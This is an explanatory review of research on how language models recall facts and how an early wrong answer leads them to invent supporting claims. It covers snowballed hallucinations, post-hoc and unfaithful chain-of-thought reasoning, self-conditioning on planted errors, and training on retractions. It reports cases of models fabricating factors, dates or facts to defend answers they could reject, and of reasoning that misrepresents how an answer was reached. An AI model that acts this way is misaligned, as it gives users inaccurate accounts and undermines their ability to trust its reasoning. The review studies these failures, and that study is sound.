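A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but the model may have no way of using it. A probe's accuracy can also depend on how statements are worded. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that signals of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to text the model has seen, and cites work in which probes trained on true and false statements failed on negated versions of them.

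Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared what 13 models could do with different prompts instead of using probes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asked it to continue or to answer a question. A model "knew" the fact only if it also answered four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model had to name the venue when given the band, and the band when given the venue. It passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were right.

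The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Missing knowledge was still the main problem in smaller models. The 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-weight version lacked 23%.

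Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model could pass the storage test on either of two prompts but had to pass all four knowledge questions. The passage may also make some answers easier to guess. Most models' training data probably repeats Wikipedia's content many times, so the 95–98% is weak evidence about facts that appear only once in the training data.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models did significantly worse when questions were reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder, so models could recognise answers that they could not produce. Rewording a question made no significant difference to overall results, although Kim and colleagues found that some rewordings bring out a right answer the model had failed to give. Both findings can be true,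 because Calderon and colleagues compared scores across whole sets of questions, and rewording can fix some answers and break others without changing the average.

### Does reasoning help?

When models built for reasoning wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. How much a model seems to know therefore depends partly on how long it is allowed to work. The strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only through reasoning, so a model that abstained whenever it failed to answer immediately would decline many questions it could have got right.

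Reasoning helps with questions like the date of a birthday, which is surprising because there are no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and it never matched real reasoning.

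The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but when it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

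The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search-enabled model, using 100 attempts at each question. On the harder set, 41.4% of attempts with only true intermediate facts reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and still found a difference, though a smaller one. They did not insert the false facts themselves, so this comparison can't establish that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

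## Why does a model defend an early mistake with invented detail?

The link between false facts and wrong answers is easier to study when the model gives the wrong answer first. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, they asked GPT-4 whether 13 is a factor of 9677, and it said no.

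Zhang and colleagues call the factorisation a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that supports an earlier wrong answer and that the same model rejects when shown the claim alone. GPT-4 had the information to rule out 13 as a factor. They argue that training has taught the model to stay consistent with its context, including its own earlier words. People who write that a number is not prime often go on to give its factors, so a factorisation is a likely continuation after "No". Since 9677 is prime, the model must either invent factors or retract its answer. They suspect that pretraining data contains few retractions, because finished documents rarely preserve their writers' corrections.

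### Answering before doing the work

Zhang and colleagues predicted snowballing on questions with two properties. First, the question leads the model to state its answer before its reasoning, as yes/no questions usually do. On their questions, the first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time for GPT-4 and 98.40% for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Second, the problem needs more sequential steps than the model can carry out before writing its first token. If both hold, the first token is partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

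The second property comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds parallel work within each layer, but no more layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the numbers inside the model have limited precision, anything it can compute while producing one token belongs to a class called TC0. A circuit of simple units can solve the problems in this class in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, because many units work at once. Tracing a route through a list of flights does not seem to belong to TC0, because a solver can't look up the flights leaving the second city until it knows which city that is.

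Nobody has proved that checking whether a network contains a route between two points is outside TC0. But it is one of the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. If TC0 included it, TC0 would include everything in L, and the standard conjecture is that it does not. The argument for primality testing is less direct. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is not in L, which would also put it outside TC0.

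The argument also holds only for large enough inputs, as they acknowledge, and their own problems are small. No route in their flight puzzles is longer than two flights. Testing whether a number below 20,000 is prime takes at most 34 trial divisions by primes, and a network could in principle do them all at once because none depends on another. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect responses that state the answer first to fail as problems grow, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't answer these particular questions in one step.

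### Three sets of questions

Each of the three sets had 500 yes/no questions, all with the same correct answer:

- **Primes:** Is this number prime? The numbers were random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- **Senators:** Did this US state ever have a senator who attended this college? The answer was always no.
- **Flights:** Given twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, is there a route from one city to another? The answer was always no.

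With the answers fixed this way, a model that was wrong would have to support its answer with a claim that was easy to check, such as a factor, a senator's name or a flight. Zhang and colleagues extracted the flight claims by hand and used GPT-3.5 to extract the factors and names. They then asked the same model about each claim in a new session, without its earlier answer. They counted a claim as snowballed if the model rejected it.

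They first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat for the 2024 conference version. All three used greedy decoding. In the table, "rejected" is the share of wrong answers whose supporting claim the model then rejected.

| Question set | GPT-3.5 wrong | Rejected | GPT-4 wrong | Rejected | LLaMA2 wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% | 50% | 87% |
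| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% | 53% | 97% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% | 94% of errors rejected, 67% wrong | |

GPT-3.5 was right on 39.87% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. (For GPT-3.5 on senators, the paper's count of 98 out of 153 gives 64%, not 69%.) On primes, GPT-3.5 stood out by accepting most of its invented factors when shown them again, so those errors may reflect poor arithmetic more than consistency with an earlier answer.

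Zhang and colleagues reran the tests in March 2024, after OpenAI had updated both models. GPT-4 was wrong on 76% of the questions and rejected 93% of its supporting claims. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 89%, worse than the year before.

### Sampling, beam search and step-by-step prompts

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 tests whether choosing tokens differently avoids errors that may start with the first token. It reduced GPT-4's average error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%, and GPT-4 still rejected 85% of its supporting claims.

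Beam search is a more promising idea because it keeps several partial responses going and picks the one with the highest overall probability. A response that starts more cautiously could overtake one that starts with a wrong "No". Zhang and colleagues could run it only on LLaMA2, with ten partial responses at a time. Errors on primes fell from 248 to 176, but errors on senators rose from 265 to 365, and the average did not change.

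Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question had a much larger effect on two of the models. The counts below are out of 1,500 questions.

| Model | Wrong, asked directly | Of these, snowballed | Wrong, step by step | Of these, snowballed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 902 | 619 | 141 | 123 |
| GPT-4 | 1,251 | 1,086 | 58 | 55 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 1,000 | 946 | 1,003 | 937 |

The original 2023 paper stresses that 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors (55 of 58) were snowballed, but GPT-4 had made 1,086 snowballed errors before. The chance of getting a snowballed error on a question fell from 72% to under 4%. In one of GPT-3.5's snowballed errors, the model wrote midway through a flight puzzle that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then used the nonexistent third flight in the next step.

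The step-by-step prompt worked less well on questions that combined three problems, such as asking which of three states had ever had a senator from Princeton. Even with it, GPT-4 was wrong on 57% of these questions and GPT-3.5 on 60%. The models often went back to giving the answer first.

### How much is a default answer?

Random guessing would have scored 50% on these questions, so it can't explain GPT-4's score of 16.6%. GPT-4 seems to have had a default answer for each type of question, usually the wrong one. Its default for primes, "not prime", would be right for about 89% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000.

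Such defaults can reverse between versions of a model. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March 2023 and 2.4% in June. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test of the same versions on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4's ability to tell primes from composites had therefore changed little between the two versions.

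Part of the improvement from step-by-step prompting may not come from better checking. GPT-4's errors on primes fell from 374 to 37, but a model that switched its default answer to "prime" would show the same fall without checking anything. In one response, the March version listed every prime it needed to try on 19997, then said none of them divided it without doing any division. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested Zhang and colleagues' 500 primes plus 500 random composites. Step-by-step prompting raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, so some of the gain was real, though roughly four in five composites in that range are easy to spot because they are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

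A tendency to give the same answer by default can explain why the first token is wrong, but not why the model then invents a factor that it will later reject. This tendency therefore affects the snowballing result less than the accuracy figures. But the follow-up questions have a similar weakness, because the correct answer was always no. A model inclined to say no would appear to recognise its mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues did not include true factors or real flights to measure that inclination. Some replies are hard to explain this way, such as when GPT-4 rejected a senator's supposed college and named the right one.

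Even that example isn't clear-cut. GPT-4 had said that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When asked whether Pennsylvania was his alma mater, GPT-4 replied that it was Bowdoin. This was counted as a snowballed hallucination, but the two replies don't strictly conflict, because a person can graduate from one institution and then attend another.

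Checking a claim is also easier than answering the original question. Ruling out 13 as a factor of 9677 takes one division, while establishing that 9677 is prime takes 25. The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce supporting details it can reject, but much weaker evidence that the model could have answered the original question correctly.

### Does the early answer cause the invention?

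Researchers would need to change only the first answer to show that it causes the false detail. Zhang and colleagues compared a claim the model made in context with a check of that claim in a separate context, so the task changed along with the context. They did not, for instance, force GPT-4 to begin with "Yes" and see whether the false factors disappeared.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model is more likely to keep an earlier answer when it can see it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice. In some trials, they hid the first answer by replacing it with "xx". Averaged over trials with different kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.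 With a visible answer and no informative advice, it never changed its answer. Seeing its earlier answer therefore made the model more likely to keep it, though this test did not ask for supporting facts.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small Gemma and Qwen models yes/no tasks and trained probes on their hidden states just before they began to reason. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. The researchers then pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer while the models reasoned. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi now wrote that he is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

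This is the most direct evidence that leaning towards an answer can produce false support for it. But the push continued at every token, so it was stronger and lasted longer than a single mistaken "No". The probes did worst on logical deduction, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning helped most on that same task, which suggests that the models were partly working out those answers as they wrote.

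Models sometimes reverse an early answer. Chen and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, when asked whether 17077 is prime, would sometimes begin with "No", work through the steps and conclude that it is. Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 correct itself in a few cases and proposed training models on examples of such corrections.

### Evidence from later models

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave the three kinds of question to 14 models, with prompts that asked for a yes or no first. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% and Llama-3 70B on 87%, while RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, was wrong on only 39%. If the three kinds are equally common, a model that always said no would be wrong on a third, so these scores again reflect the models' default answers more than their ability. Ravichander and colleagues did not ask the models to check their own claims, but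 they found that when Llama models gave the wrong education for senators, the correct information was often in a public web corpus that stood in for the models' training data.

Asking a question and its opposite avoids the problem of a fixed correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 such pairs, for example asking whether one film came out later than another and then swapping the films. They asked 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to reason before answering. Some models leaned towards the same answer both times and changed facts to support it, such as by giving one film two different release dates. This bias was consistent in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

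Rewording a question might also change which date a model recalls, and that date might then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found traces of the bias in hidden states before the reasoning began. Based on their figures, invented support seems much rarer in models trained to reason at length, at least on questions this simple.

Reasoning first does not remove the problem if the model is already leaning towards an answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and in thinking mode it still did so in 85% to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the instructions. In one response, it considered where the car might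 be parked, then dropped the point and weighed walking speed and the weather. Many responses in an early run hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which had made thinking seem to help.

One question and one small model can't show how common this is. Jo's case is also more about a neglected fact than an invented one. But it does show why we can't reliably tell when a model reached its answer from where the answer appears in the text.

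Diffusion language models can also commit to an answer early, even though they don't have to write from left to right. They can fill in tokens in a different order, so they can fix an answer before finishing the reasoning printed above it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that three such models became more accurate when made to fill in the answer later, though the set-up itself encouraged early answers.

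None of these later experiments repeats Zhang and colleagues' full test, which checks each false claim separately, on the frontier models of late 2026. The original questions are probably too easy for models that reason at length, so a useful repeat would need harder problems, balanced answers and true claims among the checks. It would also need longer responses, because *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) finds that one fabrication raises the risk of another, and raises it more in larger models.

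## Does each false claim make the next one more likely?

A long response would usually contain more errors than a short one even if no error affected the next. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The probability that *t* steps in a row all succeed is then *p<sup>t</sup>*. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake, but less than an even chance of completing 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s*:

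$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same arithmetic, small gains in accuracy let an already accurate model finish much longer tasks.

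The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, so a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so a single mistake ruins the task. The second assumption suits a calculation better than a biography. If a biography contains 40 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 13% chance that all 40 are true, but on average only two are false. If false claims make further ones more likely, the first assumption is wrong, and accuracy should fall after a mistake.

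### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and no stored facts. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, added its value to a running total, and replied with only the new total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

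Accuracy at each turn also fell as the task went on, which could be because the history was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, only its length can explain a drop since turn 1. Any further drop after errors are added must come from the errors.

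A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so the score reflected only new mistakes, not errors carried over from earlier turns. Suppose a model has written 75 instead of 57, and the next word is worth −32. The answer 43 counts as correct because 75 − 32 = 43.

Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still lost accuracy when it contained errors.

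They suggest that self-conditioning is related to the way models learn from examples in a prompt. A few correct examples help because the model continues the pattern, and a history full of wrong totals is also a pattern. This explanation fits a history with many errors better than one with a single error.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, since it rewards correct answers. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. They seem to have maintained their accuracy without detecting or correcting the planted errors.

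Prompting ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not protect them. But their flawed reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the history, so the comparison can't show whether the Qwen3 models benefited from their training or from a cleaner history. Hiding all but the most recent turns also improved accuracy in models that did not reason first, though this both removed errors from the history and shortened it.

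### Inherited errors and new ones

A single error can make many later statements false without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process and number a long series of records. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. In a second set of 20 runs, Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

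Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark all those later counts as correct because the model added one each time, even though every count would be wrong when checked against the truth. Long factual answers can contain both inherited and new errors. If a model writing a biography gives the wrong birth year and calculates the person's age from it, the wrong age is an inherited error. If it then invents a prize, that is a new one. Claim-by-claim checking counts both in the same way.

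Serval also found a rising error rate that past errors of the same kind could not explain. The model had to say whether it had seen each record's code before. Its chance of making a first mistake rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% per step after that. The later steps included codes it had last seen much longer ago, and there were more codes to confuse. A rising error rate during a response therefore does not by itself show that errors cause more errors.

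AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, also carry early errors forward. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that when nothing is visibly broken, an agent catches its own mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures show how long an error can go uncorrected, but not whether it makes new mistakes more likely.

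### False claims in long factual answers

Chakrabarti looked for the effect in long answers to factual prompts. Qwen3 models of four sizes wrote the answers with thinking switched off, and a Claude model with web search judged whether each claim had support. The table shows how often a claim was unsupported when it followed a supported claim and when it followed an unsupported one. It covers only answers with both kinds of claim.

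| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The relative risk is the third column divided by the second, before rounding. It rises with each step up in model size, which Chakrabarti takes as evidence that hallucinations snowball faster in larger models. But the difference between the two columns, in percentage points, hardly changes from the 1.7B model upwards. The relative risk keeps rising mainly because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after a supported one.

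Unsupported claims could also cluster because a model is more accurate on some subjects than others. Suppose no claim affects the next, but half of the model's answers are about obscure subjects, where 80% of claims are false, and half are about familiar ones, where 20% are false. Across all the answers, 68% of claims after a false one would be false, compared with 32% after a true one, a relative risk of about 2.1.

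Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes some of this problem. It lowered the 8B model's relative risk from 2.85 to 1.71. But in the invented example, nearly all answers with 20 claims would be mixed, so the restriction would remove very little of the problem.

A more direct test is to change an early claim and see how the later ones change. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people. They kept the first sentence of each biography in one version and made it less accurate in another, then had GPT-4o continue both. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

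| Part of the biography | Claims supported, original opening | Claims supported, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The altered opening barely changed the accuracy of what followed. Zhao and colleagues argue that models make more errors in longer answers mainly because they run out of facts they have learned well. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life, it was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than when it split the 400 words between two parts.

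They also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, which they describe as weak. This is closer to Chakrabarti's result than it sounds. If 10% of claims are false overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 19% are false after a false claim and 9% after a true one, a relative risk of just over 2. Both studies found that errors cluster, but only Zhao and colleagues changed a claim to test whether it caused later errors, and they found little sign that it did.

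Their test may have missed larger effects, because few later claims in a biography depend on the exact day someone was born. Many more depend on the person's profession or nationality. The result is good evidence that a small factual error need not spoil the rest of an answer, but weaker evidence about errors that later claims have to explain or support.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti's explanation for the clustering starts with the choice of each token. It compares a model's probabilities with those of a stronger model, called the oracle, usually a larger one from the same family. For each possible next token *x*, the disagreement is

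$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where *p<sub>M</sub>* is the model's probability and *p<sub>O</sub>* is the oracle's. Averaging over the tokens the model might write, weighted by its own probabilities, gives a total that splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

The bias is the average disagreement, and the risk is how much the disagreement varies from token to token. Suppose a model gives each of two possible years a probability of 50%. If the oracle also gives each 50%, the bias and risk are both zero. If the oracle gives them 90% and 10%, the disagreements are −0.59 and 1.61. The bias is then 0.51, or 0.26 when squared, and the risk is 1.21. The model's own probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

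Both parts shrank as models grew, but the bias shrank faster, so the risk rose from 31% of the total in the 1.7B model to 49% in the 14B model. When the first unsupported claim began, the model's own uncertainty jumped, then fell halfway back to its usual level within one token, while the variation in disagreement took three to five tokens to fall halfway back. Chakrabarti concludes that a model can sound confident again while still following a doubtful choice.

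However, the oracle is a weak substitute for the truth, because about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's own claims on the same prompts were unsupported.

To test whether the risk causes false claims, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the model as it wrote. If the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, software adjusted the model's probabilities for the next few tokens. The adjustment reduced the risk but left the average disagreement unchanged. With the best settings for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Increasing the risk did not help in four of the six models, which suggests that an arbitrary change to the probabilities would not have produced the improvement.

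But the software adjusted between 16 and 48 tokens in a typical answer of about 255, so it could have prevented errors that had nothing to do with the first one. The samples were also small, with 20 to 23 answers for each of four models, and Chakrabarti chose the best settings after seeing the results. The experiment shows that a stronger model can identify where a weaker one is likely to go wrong, but it does not isolate the effect of an earlier false claim.

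A second version came closer to doing so. It started with pairs of consecutive unsupported claims and adjusted only the tokens between them, which prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. But every second claim was already false, so any change could only improve the result. In the earlier table, the 1.7B to 8B models followed an unsupported claim with a supported one 32–50% of the time. Simply regenerating the second claim might therefore have worked about as well, but Chakrabarti did not test this.

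Semantic entropy detects guessing by measuring how much repeated answers disagree, so a lower score is a weaker sign of guessing. The average score was 28–34% lower for the unsupported claims that immediately followed the first one than for the first one itself. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims, so a detector that works best on the first error could miss many others.

Chakrabarti's adaptation of semantic entropy may explain part of this drop. It compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and grouped those answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a model invents a prize that none of the other answers mention, all 25 go into the third group and the entropy is zero. An unusual detail can therefore get a low score even if the model has no settled belief about it.

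### Are larger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's paper opens by stating that bigger language models are less reliable. This claim is based on the relative increase in the rate of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to its end. Multiplying out the figures for LongFact++, the set of 401 prompts used in most of the experiments, gives approximate rates at the end.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
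|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model has by far the largest relative rise, but it makes the fewest unsupported claims at both the start and the end. Its rate at the end is lower than the 1.7B model's rate at the start. The smallest model could not have had a large relative rise, because its rate started at 63% and could not exceed 100%.

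Chakrabarti's claim has more support on a smaller set of prompts about subjects from real chatbot conversations. On these prompts, the same calculation gives a rise from 59% to about 82% for the 4B model and from 45% to about 85% for the 32B model. The larger model seems to lose its whole advantage by the end, though the margins of error are wide. Over the full answers, it was still slightly more accurate, with 37% of its claims supported compared with 33% for the 4B model. Larger models can therefore lose accuracy faster within an answer, but this is not evidence that they are less accurate overall.

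### How one answer affects the next

A model's earlier answer can influence a later one even if neither is false. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models, with 0.5 billion to 73 billion weights, on yes/no questions about 120 subjects. Each subject had six questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Asking every pair of questions about the same subject in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs.

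Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how its second answer changed. The two conversations differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. On average, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except Qwen3-0.6B, where the change was 71 points.

To look for the cause inside the models, Armstrong subtracted each model's hidden state after "No" from its hidden state after "Yes" and averaged the differences across questions. This gave a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers in the hidden state. Fixing the hidden states at their usual value along this direction, over a range of layers, left at most 17% of the first answer's effect. In the models trained to follow instructions, doing the same with a random direction left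 at least 75%.

The direction records whether the model said yes or no, so removing it should weaken the influence of that answer. More surprisingly, removing a single direction was enough for questions about chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. In two Qwen3 models, removing it also switched at least a third of the answers to questions asked alone between yes and no, so the direction did more than record the earlier answer.

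In many models, answering "Yes" to the first question made "Yes" to the second less likely in most pairs, so the models were not simply repeating themselves. Such answers can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the first answer's influence also depended on the prompt. One Qwen3 model usually moved away from its first answer when told to respond as a member of the public taking a survey, and towards it when told to respond as a helpful assistant.

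These were judgments that could often reasonably go either way, and Armstrong supplied the first answer each time. The experiment shows that a single word from a model can influence its later answers through a shared internal signal, but not that one invented fact leads to another.

### Do these studies measure the same effect?

All these experiments concern the influence of earlier output, but they differ in what that output is and what happens next.

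| Study | Earlier output | Later effect measured | Did the researchers change the earlier output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Many wrong totals | New mistakes in updating the total | Yes |
| Serval | One wrong count | The same error carried forward | Yes |
| Chakrabarti | Unsupported claims by the model | Further unsupported claims | No, only the probabilities of later tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | A less accurate first sentence | Further unsupported claims | Yes |
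| Armstrong | A single "Yes" or "No" | A different answer to another question | Yes |

The clearest effects come from sums, counts and yes/no judgments, where the researchers could control the earlier output exactly. None of those tasks involves recalling a fact and getting it wrong. Chakrabarti studied invented facts but did not isolate the effect of one claim on the next. Zhao and colleagues did change facts, with almost no effect.

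These results can be consistent if an error matters most when later text has to build on it. A running count has to continue from the last number, and in the 2023 snowballing experiments, a model that had wrongly said a number was not prime had to give factors to support its answer. A biography can continue after a wrong birth date without mentioning it again. Having many earlier errors may also make further errors more likely by setting a pattern, as in the running-sum task, even if no later step depends on any particular one.

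A better test would change one claim that later claims depend on, such as a scientist's field, and generate the rest of the answer many times from both versions. It would also need to separate inherited errors from new ones and include models that reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the effect in sums, but Chakrabarti and Armstrong both switched reasoning off, and Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. It is unknown whether reasoning also removes the effect in long factual answers.

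## Can an early error be caught before it spreads?

An error does least harm if the model corrects it immediately, before later text depends on it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models seldom do this because their training text contains few retractions. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait" and "however" in public fine-tuning datasets. In four ordinary sets of example answers, at least three-quarters of the answers contained none of these words. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 of them in one set and 170 in the other.

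### Training on corrected mistakes

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding retractions to the training text would help. They pretrained models on computer-generated school math problems. Each step of a solution names a quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school, and calculates it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before calculating the others it depends on.

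The models' hidden states often contained a sign of the mistake. After the model named a quantity, a probe could predict with 99% accuracy whether that quantity could be calculated yet, though it caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. When the probe detected an error, Ye and colleagues sent the model back to the end of the previous sentence. This raised accuracy on one set of the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%, while a perfect detector helped much more. *FactCorrector* (2026) likewise notes that correction during writing depends on how well a critic model can judge unfinished text.

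Changing the training text worked better. At the start of a step, a program sometimes inserted a quantity that could not yet be computed, then a token meaning "go back", then the correct step. With a 50% chance of a false start at each step, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78% to about 94%. The models trained on the same number of tokens as before, so they saw fewer problems. The test problems needed 23 operations, while those in training needed at most 15.

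Training on mistakes did not teach the models to make many more of them. When false starts occur 20% of the time in the training data, a correct start is still the more likely continuation, and models trained at that rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Models trained at a 50% rate went back two to four times per problem.

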